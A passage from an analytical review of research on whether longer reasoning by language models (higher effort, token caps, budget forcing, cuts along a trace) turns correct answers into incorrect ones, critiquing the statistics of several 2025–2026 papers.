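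If the typical answer is far from the correct one, a little more spread raises the average reward because some answers now land near the correct one. With too much spread, the reward falls again because most answers land far away. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward peaks at s² = d² − w². For example, with d = 2 and w = 0.5, the average reward is 0.010 at s = 0.5, peaks at 0.121 at about s = 1.9, and falls to 0.073 at s = 5. If d is smaller than w, the typical answer is already good and any extra spread lowers the reward.

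This account predicts that, across a whole benchmark, more reasoning would at first raise accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong, but would only lower it on questions the model usually gets right. Average accuracy would rise as long as the gains on the first group exceeded the losses on the second.

As evidence, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. Entropy rose slowly at first and then steeply, at about the lengths where accuracy fell. But almost any explanation would predict that, because a model that loses track of the problem or gets stuck in a loop will also give more varied answers. A better test would look at the wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly before the added reasoning. If those answers are scattered,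 the account is probably right, but if they are mostly the same, the model has switched to a particular wrong answer and spread has little to do with the drop in accuracy.

The early rise from 82.2% to 87.3% is a real improvement, although the researchers also call it an illusion because the typical answer in their simplified model never gets better. A mathematics problem has one correct answer and near misses get no credit, so the rise means that the language model became more likely to answer correctly. Part of the rise may come from letting the model finish its work. The steep decline is weak evidence about effort settings, because a model at high effort stops on its own, without anyone adding "Wait" to keep it going.

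### Results from 2026

Both of those papers tested 2025 models that newer ones have since surpassed. By contrast, in the pseudo-word experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was less easily distracted at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. Papers from 2026 still report large falls in accuracy, although output limits may have caused two of the largest. The table shows the range of losses that is possible given the two averages.

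| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, % | Possible losses, % of questions | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on HiToM, lowest to highest effort | 83.8 → 69.3 | 14.5 to 30.7 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on CaveBench, low to high | 15.5 → 8.0 | 7.5 to 15.5 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on CaveBench, medium to high | 21.5 → 8.0 | 13.5 to 21.5 | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol on CaveBench, low to high | 59.5 → 74.0 | 0 to 26.0 | yes, a rise |
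| GPT-5.6-sol on TASTE-BENCH, lowest to highest | down 0.2 points | 0.2 to about 42 | no |
| GPT-5.6-luna on TASTE-BENCH, lowest to highest | up 2.2 points | 0 to 49 at most | probably not |

The o3 result comes from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 2025 models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The HiToM questions nest beliefs up to four deep, as in what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks. A 14.5-point drop would be statistically significant with fewer than 100 questions, and HiToM has more than 200 at its easiest level alone. On ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations with shallower nesting, reasoning effort made almost no difference.

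But Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so many of these responses had probably hit the limit before R1 could answer. If o3 ran under the same limit, its drop in accuracy could have the same cause, because higher effort uses more tokens before the answer.

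The paper also compares Qwen3-32B's answers to each question with reasoning on and off. On the most deeply nested HiToM questions, the model got 58 right both ways, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. Average accuracy rose here, with the number of correct answers going from 97 to 107, even though the model got 39 of the original 97 wrong when it reasoned. These are single runs, so chance accounts for some of the 39, and the output limit may account for others.

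Gemini's fall on *CaveBench*, the benchmark about machines seen from the inside, probably has a similar explanation. It solved 43 of the 200 questions at medium effort, its best setting, and 16 at high, so at least 27 correct answers became incorrect. The fall is significant regardless of how many answers flipped in each direction (exact test, p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that extra effort may draw attention to more details in the images, which the model then misreads. However, they limited Gemini's first response to 6,144 tokens, and at high effort it used 5,870 on average, so at least 70% of the responses must have come within 1,000 tokens of the limit. When a response contained no usable answer, the researchers sent a second request for the model to finish at low effort. Many of the "high effort" answers may therefore come from reasoning that was cut off and then completed at low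 effort. GPT-6.1 Sol had a limit of 8,192 tokens and used only 3,330 on average at high effort, and its accuracy rose with each increase in effort. Running Gemini again with a much higher limit would show how much of its fall remains.

On TASTE-BENCH, accuracy barely changes with more reasoning. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) introduced this benchmark, which is built from records of agents doing software and research work. Each of its 502 questions presents a point where the agent could have gone two ways, and the model has to choose the one that turned out better. An answer counts only if the model picks the correct option in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell by 0.2 points, a net loss of one question, and GPT-5.6-luna's rose by 2.2 points, a net gain of eleven. Wang's approximation suggests that a model with GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy would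 lose roughly 60 questions between two runs at the same setting and gain about as many, so a net change of eleven would not be unusual by chance.

Pan and colleagues found that both models reasoned longest on the questions with the lowest accuracy, where the evidence for the better choice appears only much later in the agent's work. Changing the effort setting on these questions barely affected accuracy, even though longer reasoning went with wrong answers across questions, as it did in the sorted responses of Gema and colleagues.

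## Experiments that limit or force the number of tokens

Token caps and budget forcing let the experimenter control how long a model reasons, which effort settings and prompts leave to the model. They should therefore give a cleaner test of whether longer reasoning turns correct answers into incorrect ones. The highest rates of correct-to-incorrect flips in this literature come from such experiments, but the two most detailed ones have serious problems. In one, the larger budgets could not have caused most of the flips, and in the other, the published counts are impossible.

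### Seven caps at temperature 0

Guedes de Souza and Panisson sent every question in GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond to four open-weight models under seven token caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096. That took 56,476 calls, all at temperature 0. They sorted each model's results on a question into four types:

- correct at every cap
- wrong at every cap
- wrong at first, then correct from some cap onwards
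- non-monotone, meaning correct at one cap and wrong at the next at least once

Between 3.6% and 25.8% of questions were non-monotone, partly because a larger cap had cut off some responses. When the researchers counted only finished responses, the range was about 3% to 19%. The rate fell from 25.8% to 19.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, and from 11.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. The researchers also found 1,193 pairs of finished responses in which the answer was correct under a smaller cap and wrong under a larger one, which they take as proof that overthinking is a genuine reasoning failure.

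That conclusion doesn't follow, because raising a cap can't by itself change a response that had already finished. The prompts in this study never mention the cap, so a model receives the same input at every cap. In each of the 1,193 pairs, a model therefore wrote different text in response to the same prompt, probably because the outputs of served models vary even at temperature 0.

A larger cap can cause a real loss only when the smaller cap cuts the model off just after it writes a correct answer, and the larger cap lets it continue and switch to a wrong one. This requires an unfinished response under the smaller cap, so it can't explain any of the 1,193 pairs.

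The serving arrangements left plenty of room for variation. Hosting companies ran all four models, and three different companies ran Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Hosting companies | Pairs on GSM8K | Pairs on MATH-500 | Pairs on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 550 | 88 | 74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 65 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 159 | 93 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 46 | 52 | 8 |

Llama 3.1 8B accounts for 60% of the pairs. Its accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 68.7% at 1,024 tokens to 67.0% at 4,096, a net loss of about 22 problems. If different companies handled the calls at different caps, the results partly reflect differences between hosts, but the paper does not report which company handled which cap. The number of hosts can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B had one host and still produced 297 pairs. Qwen3-32B had two hosts and few pairs, but it also finished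 fewer responses, so there were fewer to compare.

Verma got a very different result on a single system by raising the cap for Qwen3-8B from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, with the same serving software throughout. Seven final answers changed, with one loss and no gains. The score at 1,024 tokens also differed by one problem in a separate sweep with the same software, so a repeat at the same cap might produce a single loss too. At lower caps, which cut off many responses, Verma counted 197 gains and no losses between 256 and 1,024 tokens on 512 problems.

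Verma also measured how many correct answers a model can lose when only the serving setup changes. Prefix caching saves work by reusing earlier computation for text that several prompts share. Switching it on changed the generated text for 34% to 47% of GSM8K prompts, depending on the model, and 1.1% to 2.0% of all answers changed from correct to wrong. Average accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers changed from wrong to correct.

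### Why the rates look high

A loss rate of 1% or 2% between two runs can lead to a much higher rate of non-monotone questions over seven caps, because a question counts as non-monotone if it goes from correct to wrong at any step. If a question has a 90% chance of being solved in each run and the runs are independent, two runs go from correct to wrong 9% of the time, while four runs contain at least one such drop 26% of the time. Runs at temperature 0 are more alike than independent runs, so the real figures would be lower, but they would also grow with the number of caps.

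Guessing probably contributes to the high flip rates on GPQA, which Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute to harder problems being more prone to overthinking. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on GPQA at 512 tokens with only 21.2% accuracy, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that is close to guessing will change its answer easily when the text varies.

The researchers also found that different models rarely lose the same questions. Among finished responses, 10.1% of the GSM8K questions that were non-monotone for at least one model were non-monotone for two or more, compared with 6.4% on MATH-500 and 13.8% on GPQA. They conclude that overthinking depends on the model and not on the question, but chance would produce about the same overlap. If each of four models lost 5% of the questions at random, 8% of the questions lost by at least one model would be lost by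 two or more. If each lost 10%, 15% would be.

Most of the drops occurred at caps of 1,024 tokens or more, which the researchers took as a sign that extra tokens derail the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a model can only lose a correct answer if it gave one at a smaller cap, and few responses finish under the smallest caps.

The study has no repeated runs at the same cap, so the share of its losses due to noise is unknown. Running each model seven times at 4,096 tokens with one hosting company, and counting losses the same way, would provide the missing control. Until then, the 3% to 19% is best read as a measure of how unstable the hosted models were.

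### Missing answers at short budgets

Many responses marked wrong at short budgets were cut off before they gave an answer. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), between 78% and 100% of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished at 1,024 tokens, and the researchers counted all of these as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that a cap of 1,024 tokens lowered reasoning models' accuracy on simple arithmetic by up to 36%. One of the models tested, Phi-4-reasoning, normally used about 6,000 tokens per answer.

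*Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures how much of the loss in accuracy comes from missing answers. It uses 19,200 stored responses by gpt-oss-20b to 120 competition problems, half from an archive labelled "low" effort and half from one labelled "high". A simulated program makes up to 16 attempts at a problem, one after another, within a shared token budget, and returns the most common finished answer. When the budget runs out, the program either stops immediately or lets the current attempt finish first. If no attempt has produced an answer, it abstains, which counts as wrong.

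| Budget, tokens | Low: stop at the limit, % | Low: finish the attempt, % | High: stop at the limit, % | High: finish the attempt, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 37.25 | 50.13 | 18.54 | 61.58 |
| 8,000 | 46.96 | 52.79 | 33.71 | 61.92 |
| 16,000 | 52.83 | 55.50 | 47.21 | 62.42 |
| 32,000 | 57.00 | 57.63 | 62.00 | 63.25 |

At 4,000 tokens, letting the attempt finish raised accuracy in the high archive by 43.04 points. The whole gain came from cases where the program had previously abstained, and no correct answer was lost. In the low archive, accuracy rose by 12.88 points. Replacing abstentions added 11.54 points, correcting wrong answers added 1.50, and losing correct answers subtracted 0.17.

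The program used more tokens to reach the higher accuracy, averaging 18,729 per problem in the high archive instead of 4,000. It still abstained 32% of the time, because the first attempt had reached the archive's limit of 32,768 tokens.

The table also shows how a tight budget can make high effort look harmful. With a hard stop at 4,000 tokens, the high archive scores 18.7 points below the low one, so at least 18.7% of results must go from correct to wrong. At 32,000 tokens, the high archive scores five points higher. The comparison is rough because both system prompts asked for medium effort and only a second set of instructions said "low" or "high". Still, someone who ran only the 4,000-token test would report a large loss from reasoning harder, when the loss came from stopping the model before it had finished.

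Forcing an answer instead of cutting off the response recovers some of these losses. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 0.6% on AIME problems when a cap of 4,216 tokens ended the response. When the researchers ended the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and had the model answer in the remaining tokens, it scored 9.4%.

The difference can be large at long budgets too. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. One of them scored 41.4% when it was forced to answer after 16,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 27.8% when it had 32,000 tokens and no forced answer. So at least 13.6% of the questions went from correct to wrong, although much of the drop is probably due to reasoning that never ended. The uncompressed model scored 90.0% and 90.2% under the same conditions.

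Programming tasks make the problem worse because the answer takes many tokens. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small and mid-sized open models 32,000 tokens per task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses used the whole budget on reasoning and contained no code. The researchers detected repetitive loops in 94% of these responses. But long reasoning didn't always involve loops, since 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer contained none.

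Twist and colleagues also cut off models' reasoning at set lengths and had them write their answers. This raised the average accuracy of NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B by almost 20 points compared with letting it reason freely. Another NVIDIA model, OpenReason-7B, did best with no reasoning. But Qwen3-32B rarely ran out of tokens on most of the benchmarks, and reasoning improved its accuracy by 25 and 30 points on two sets of hard programming problems.

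Dropping unfinished responses from the analysis isn't enough, because models tend to finish the easier questions first. In the study by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, Qwen3-32B had not finished its response on 59.7% of GPQA questions at 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500 at the same cap, gpt-oss-20b ranked first when unfinished responses counted as wrong, but Qwen3-32B ranked first on the questions that all four models had finished. A transition table with three outcomes (correct, wrong and no answer) avoids choosing between these rules. It also separates losses that a higher limit might fix from those where the model gave a wrong answer.

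### Budget forcing from 500 to 16,000 tokens

Budget forcing makes every response end in an answer and lets longer reasoning continue from shorter reasoning, so in principle it is a better test for correct-to-incorrect flips. Zhou and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B at 32 lengths, from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. Their main test used the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, at temperature 0.

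DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper's best-known claim is that losses overtake gains at about 7,000 tokens. This claim is based on a table that lists, for each starting length, all the flips between that length and 16,000 tokens. The same table appears in the April 2026 preprint and the version published in July.

By the accounting identity, gains minus losses must equal the change in the number of correct answers. The last column below converts the paper's own accuracies into problems:

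| From this length to 16,000 tokens | Gains listed | Losses listed | Gains minus losses | Change implied by the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | +80 | +10.3 |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | +35 | +5.0 |
| 6,000 | 67 | 58 | +9 | +2.8 |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | −18 | +0.7 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | −55 | −0.5 |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | −72 | 0 |

None of the rows match. A net loss of 55 problems out of 60 after 12,000 tokens would leave the model with at most five correct answers, or 8%, but its reported accuracy is 54.9%. A net gain of 80 problems is impossible because there are only 60.

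The losses also increase down the table when they should decrease. Every loss after 12,000 tokens is also a loss after 2,000, so the first row can't have fewer losses than the fifth. And the last row should be empty, because 16,000 is the largest budget.

Two other interpretations of the table don't fit its numbers either. If each row covered a single 500-token step, no row could contain more than 60 flips, since a problem can flip only once per step, but the row for 1,000 tokens lists 173. If the counts came from many repeated runs, the net changes would be larger than the values in the last column but would have the same signs, and at 8,000 tokens the signs are opposite.

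The reported accuracies also have problems. With one answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy can only be a multiple of 1.67%, and 55.8% would mean 33.5 correct answers. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they describe a single deterministic answer at each length. They also report a 95% interval of −1.4 to −0.4 points for the final dip, which is narrower than the 1.67 points one problem is worth. The paper lists an average fall of 0.2 points per step for s1-32B between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but the model's reported accuracy rises from 47.1% to 47.6% over that range.

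The claimed crossover at 7,000 tokens therefore has no support. If losses had outnumbered gains from there on, accuracy would have fallen, but in the paper's figures it keeps rising until 12,000 tokens. The later dip is about half a problem.

### Reading the lost cases

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 AIME losses by hand. They classed 54 of them (67.5%) as genuine overthinking, where the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. In another 16 cases the model tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 the text became repetitive or unfocused.

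These proportions are hard to trust. The flip table lists only 31 losses from 1,000 tokens onwards. The first step, from 500 to 1,000, could add at most about 17, because the model had only that many correct answers to lose. The total is therefore at most about 48, too few for a sample of 80. In the main example, said to be from AIME 2024, the model changed the correct answer, 220, to 198. No AIME 2024 problem has the answer 220, so the example is at least mislabelled.

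Even with sound data, the researchers couldn't have shown that reconsidering does harm by reading only the responses that changed from correct to incorrect. A model also writes that it should double-check when it corrects a mistake, so they would have needed to read a sample of responses that changed from incorrect to correct as well. Budget forcing complicates this further because the experimenters insert the word "Wait" themselves.

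*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) suggests that words of reconsideration such as "Wait" are a poor guide to what a model does. The researchers inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after a correct step in the reasoning of an open OLMo-3 model, then checked whether the model restated the result of that step with a different value. The value changed no more often after "Wait," than after "Next," (a difference of −1.2 points, with a 95% interval of −4.5 to +2.0). Judges reading the text still thought that "Wait," made the model revise the step more often, but only 28 of the 349 revisions they identified at the last stage of training showed a changed value. The experiment tested single steps and not final answers, so it doesn't rule out that repeated "Wait"s eventually turn correct answers into incorrect ones.

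To check that the decline was not caused by forcing, Zhou and colleagues also let DeepSeek-R1-32B stop by itself on 560 AIME and MATH-500 problems. Its accuracy was 71.9% on responses under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% on those over 12,000. But most of the long responses were to difficult problems, as the researchers note, so accuracy would be expected to fall with length even if long reasoning helped. The total of 309 correct answers is also surprisingly low. It means the model solved at most 62% of the 500 MATH-500 problems, while the uncompressed 1.7-billion-parameter model in *ThinkBit* scored 90%.

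Parts of the paper are still usable. The shape of the accuracy curve, with large early gains and little change after about 8,000 tokens, is plausible and matches other work on budget forcing. The three types of loss reasonably describe how a model could lose a correct answer, as long as nobody relies on the percentages. The GPQA results are more consistent than the AIME results, because the flip ratios fit the accuracies if each ratio refers to a single step. GPQA accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a drop of about five questions. Even if the model lost five correct answers and gained none, p would be 0.06.

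### Better evidence of losses under forcing

*ThinkBit* provides a clearer case, although in a model damaged by heavy compression. One compressed version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.6% on MATH-500 when forced to answer after 4,000 tokens and 28.8% when forced to answer after 16,000. The net loss of 39 questions is statistically significant however many answers flipped in each direction (p below 0.04). Missing answers are an unlikely explanation because the researchers forced an answer at both lengths. The uncompressed model improved from 82.4% to 90.0% over the same range, so the result is weak evidence about models in normal use.

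Repeatedly restarting a model that has already finished can also lower accuracy. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) cut each response where it began to give its final answer, added a cue such as "Wait", and let the model continue, up to 20 times. The responses became longer and less accurate. In one example, the model got the right answer and reached it again after two restarts. After the third, it reopened parts of the problem it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

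This is evidence that forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point can turn correct answers into incorrect ones. But a user who selects high effort doesn't normally force the model to continue past that point.

### Requested budgets that models don't follow

Experimenters who can't control how a model generates text can still ask it to reason for a certain length. Models often don't comply. Verma asked two Qwen models to keep their reasoning within 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K problems:

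| Tokens requested | Average used by Qwen3-8B | Average used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Qwen3-8B went over the 256-token limit on 82.5% of the problems. Quadrupling the requested budget to 1,024 tokens increased its reasoning length by only 70%, and its accuracy went from 92.0% to 89.3%, which Verma attributes to noise. Labelling these conditions "256" and "1,024" would greatly overstate the difference in reasoning length.

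Twist and colleagues found a similar result with longer reasoning. They asked their seven models to use no more than 8,000 tokens before writing code. Only OLMo3-7B responded strongly, with its share of responses over the limit falling from 36% to 22%. Most of the others changed little, and OpenReason-7B went over the limit more often than before. Vaguer requests could do more harm. Asking Qwen3-32B to be concise or to consider only a few key points lowered its accuracy by 17 to 19 points, even though it had seldom run out of tokens before.

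Limits set through a provider's software can fail as well. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, studied whether longer reasoning reduces biases in decision-making, and requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens through a service that passes requests on to different providers. The average numbers of reasoning tokens were:

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
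|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The limits applied directly only to Claude Haiku 4.5, which never exceeded them. Nothing enforced them for the two open-weight models, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit on 79% of calls and Qwen3 on 52%. For GPT-5.1, the service converted the limit into an effort level, and all three limits produced practically the same amount of reasoning. Comparing GPT-5.1's answers at 1,024 and 8,192 tokens would in effect compare two runs with the same budget, so any answers that changed from correct to incorrect would most likely be noise.

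Kraishan therefore analysed the results by the number of tokens the models actually used. This avoids misleading labels, but the model again determines the length, so confusion could explain both the length and the errors. Comparing the groups by requested budget avoids that problem, provided that average token use really differed between them.

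## Reading a model's answer at points along its reasoning

Most of the experiments so far compared one run with another. Researchers can also follow a single run and find out what the model would have answered earlier in its reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question in the normal way, and the researchers save the finished reasoning trace.
2. They cut the trace at chosen points, such as every tenth of its length or every line break.
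3. After each cut, they add a fixed phrase that makes the model stop reasoning and answer.
4. They score each of these intermediate answers as well as the final one.

Take the earlier question about how many divisors of 3,600 are perfect squares, where the correct answer is 12. Suppose a model answers 9, 8, 12, 12 and 11 at five cuts, and its final answer is 11. This is an in-chain loss, meaning at least one intermediate answer was correct but the final answer is wrong.

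The rate of in-chain losses doesn't measure how many questions users would lose by switching from low to high effort. The intermediate and final answers share the same reasoning up to the cut, while low-effort and high-effort runs are separate attempts. A low-effort run also ends when the model stops on its own, but a cut can fall in the middle of a calculation.

### Loss rates with a cut at every step

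Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, applied the method to five models that reason about pictures as well as text. They split each trace into steps at every line break, and also had the models answer with no reasoning. To force an answer, they added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of a boxed final answer.

The loss rate is the share of questions a model got right at some point in its reasoning but wrong at the end. For instance, on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, R1-VL was right at some point, including the end, on 88.1% of questions and right at the end on 80.3%, so its loss rate was 7.8%. The table shows in-chain losses as a percentage of all questions.

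| Benchmark | DualMind-VLM | MM-Eureka | ThinkLite-VL | VL-Rethinker | R1-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| VMCBench (multiple-choice questions about images) | 4.4 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| MMStar (general image understanding) | 7.1 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 6.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 14.2 |

Rates were higher on two harder mathematics benchmarks. On MathVerse, DualMind-VLM lost 11.2% and R1-VL lost 15.7%. On MathVision, R1-VL lost 23.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 21% as the largest gap.

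The researchers then tested two models on text-only questions and found even higher rates:

| Model and benchmark | Average steps | Right at some point, % | Right at the end, % | Lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 125.5 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 177.1 | 84.7 | 64.4 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 372.5 | 91.7 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 514.2 | 72.2 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

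The AIME scores can't come from a single run on all 30 problems, since 58.3% would be 17.5 correct answers. They must be averages over several runs, or cover only some of the problems.

Caldarella and colleagues also plotted the probability that a picture-reading model remains correct after its first correct answer. It drops quickly and levels off at about 20% after 100 further steps. But the average trace had only about 17 steps, so very few traces continued for another 100, and those probably came from questions that were unusually hard for the model. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence about a typical question.

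### Loss rates with ten cuts

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length. Their questions were all multiple choice, so they could end the reasoning at each cut and read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token. They took the most probable letter as the intermediate answer. They tested three Qwen3 models and the two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with three runs of each.

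Accuracy generally rose along the trace. On GPQA, it rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. Between those two points, 7–11% of answers changed from correct to incorrect on GPQA and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro. These figures leave out every question that a model got right only in the middle of its reasoning.

*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same method but counts a correct answer at any cut. The author was prompted by a chart in which Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on SWE-Bench Pro at max effort than at extra-high. That chart compares separate runs, while the post examines answers within single runs of a much smaller model, Gemma 4-12b.

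| Definition of a loss | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Any in-chain loss | 12.2% (122 questions) | 28.8% (57 questions) |
| Stricter definition | 3.7% (37 questions) | 7.6% (15 questions) |

The stricter category, which the author calls "normalised loss", covers less than a third of the original cases. On GPQA, the rate under the looser definition is almost three times the highest rate Ballon and colleagues found. Gemma may be less stable than their models, but nine earlier answers that could be correct will also produce more losses than one.

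The author hypothesises that models sometimes enter a state of "fragile correctness", in which they favour the right answer but further reasoning can move them away from it. To test this, the author reran the questions on which Gemma had lost a correct answer. Gemma lost a correct answer again in 46.8% of cases, much more often than on questions it had answered correctly at the end or got wrong throughout.

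### Lucky guesses

A model that is only guessing will often be right at some point. With four options and nine independent guesses, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.75⁹ = 92.5%

If the final answer is also a guess, it is wrong three times out of four. A model that only guesses would therefore show an in-chain loss on 0.925 × 0.75, or 69%, of such questions, even though the extra reasoning would have done no harm.

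Real guesses are less independent than this. The text up to the 60% cut contains all the text up to the 50% cut, so if the model was leaning towards option B at the first, it will probably still lean towards B at the second. Some models also prefer a particular letter whatever the question. A model that makes the same guess at every cut and at the end never shows a loss. The nine cuts may amount to only two or three separate guesses, but even those produce many losses:

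| Independent guesses before the final one | Chance of an in-chain loss, four options | Chance of an in-chain loss, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 43% | 24% |
| 9 | 69% | 55% |

If Gemma had to guess on 40% of the GPQA questions, chance alone would produce losses on 17% of the benchmark when the nine cuts amounted to three independent guesses, and on 28% when they amounted to nine. The measured loss rate was 28.8%.

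Luck can also explain the losses that Ballon and colleagues found, even though they used only one early answer. Their models ended up wrong on 27–51% of GPQA questions. If the models had guessed at random on those questions before reasoning, they would have got a quarter of them right, and the comparison would show losses of 7–13%, against a measured 7–11%. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, the same calculation gives about 2–4%, against a measured 4–5%. The researchers suggest that long reasoning occasionally leads models to wrong answers on harder questions, which would explain why GPQA has more losses. But lucky guesses are also more common on GPQA because it has fewer options.

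The 46.8% recurrence in the Gemma study doesn't rule out luck either. Independent guessing would produce a loss in 69% of reruns with four options and 55% with ten, so a model that guesses somewhat less independently could easily produce 46.8%. The author concedes that the model may find these questions hard. The two comparison groups don't rule out luck, because a model is probably more certain of its answer on questions that it gets right at the end or wrong throughout. A better comparison group would be questions with the same solve probability on which Gemma had not shown a loss the first time. One reader suggested continuing several times from the point where the answer was correct, instead of rerunning the whole question.

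In about a quarter of the reruns, Gemma gave a correct answer a probability above 0.9 and then switched to an incorrect one. The author takes the high probability as a sign that these correct answers are less likely to be guesses. It does make a random choice at the cut unlikely, but a model can also give a high probability to an answer it reached by luck. If the trace contains a faulty argument that happens to end at the right option, the next token will almost certainly be that option's letter. Ballon and colleagues found that their models' confidence rose along the trace whether their answers were right or wrong.

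Several studies reduce the role of luck by drawing more than one answer at each cut. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) samples 128 answers after every line of reasoning and records the share that are correct. The share can still be 100% when the trace has reached the right answer by accident, since all 128 answers start from the same text. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) has the model finish its reasoning separately many times from each cut, an approach related to that of *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025).

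### Whether free-form answers rule out luck

Caldarella and colleagues reply to the objection about guessing by comparing answer formats. Of the questions a model had solved at some point, it later got 11% wrong when they were multiple choice and 24% wrong when it had to write its own answer. They argue that random changes of answer would instead cause more losses on multiple choice, because a random choice among a few options is much more likely to be right than a random written answer.

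This is a good argument against blind guessing, at least when there are only a few cuts. With enough cuts, even blind guesses sometimes succeed. AIME answers have 1,000 possible values, and Qwen3's average trace had more than 370 steps. That many independent random guesses would include the right answer 31% of the time. Qwen3 doesn't make a new random guess at each step, so its actual chance of succeeding by blind guessing must be far lower.

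A model can waver between a few plausible answers even when the question isn't multiple-choice. For example, it may switch between three ways of setting up a problem. Suppose a model picks at random from ten candidates, one of which is correct, at each of 17 cuts and again at the end. Its chance of an in-chain loss is 75%, almost the same as the 74% for a four-option question with as many cuts. Having more candidates makes the model less likely to pick the correct answer at each cut, but also more likely to give a wrong final answer.

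Difficulty is another possible explanation for the gap between the two formats. AI2D, VMCBench and MMStar are multiple-choice benchmarks, so the free-form questions come from the three mathematics benchmarks. Two of these, MathVerse and MathVision, are the hardest in the set. As with losses between budgets, a harder benchmark leaves more room for in-chain losses. DualMind-VLM's results show how much this matters:

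| Benchmark | Wrong at the end, % of questions | In-chain losses, % of questions | In-chain losses, % of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 16.7 | 3.9 | 23 |
| VMCBench | 19.1 | 4.4 | 23 |
| MathVista | 25.3 | 6.6 | 26 |
| MMStar | 35.6 | 7.1 | 20 |
| MathVerse | 50.3 | 11.2 | 22 |

The loss rate on MathVerse is almost three times the rate on AI2D, but on both benchmarks a little over a fifth of the wrong answers had been correct at some point. MM-Eureka and R1-VL also show no increase in this share on MathVerse. For these models, the higher loss rate on MathVerse seems to come from there being more wrong answers, not from the models being more likely to switch away from a correct one.

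The text-only results are mixed. InternS1 went from a correct answer to a wrong one on a larger share of questions in AIME than in GPQA, but the share of its wrong answers that had once been correct was about the same (55% and 57%). For Qwen3, that share was 80% on AIME and 50% on GPQA. Its final accuracy was similar on the two, so difficulty can't explain the gap, but its AIME traces were three times as long, which gave it three times as many chances to be counted as correct at some point.

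These comparisons use whole benchmarks, which differ in more than answer format. It would be more informative to give a model the same mathematics questions with and without answer options, using the same number of cuts for each.

### The number of cuts and the forced answer

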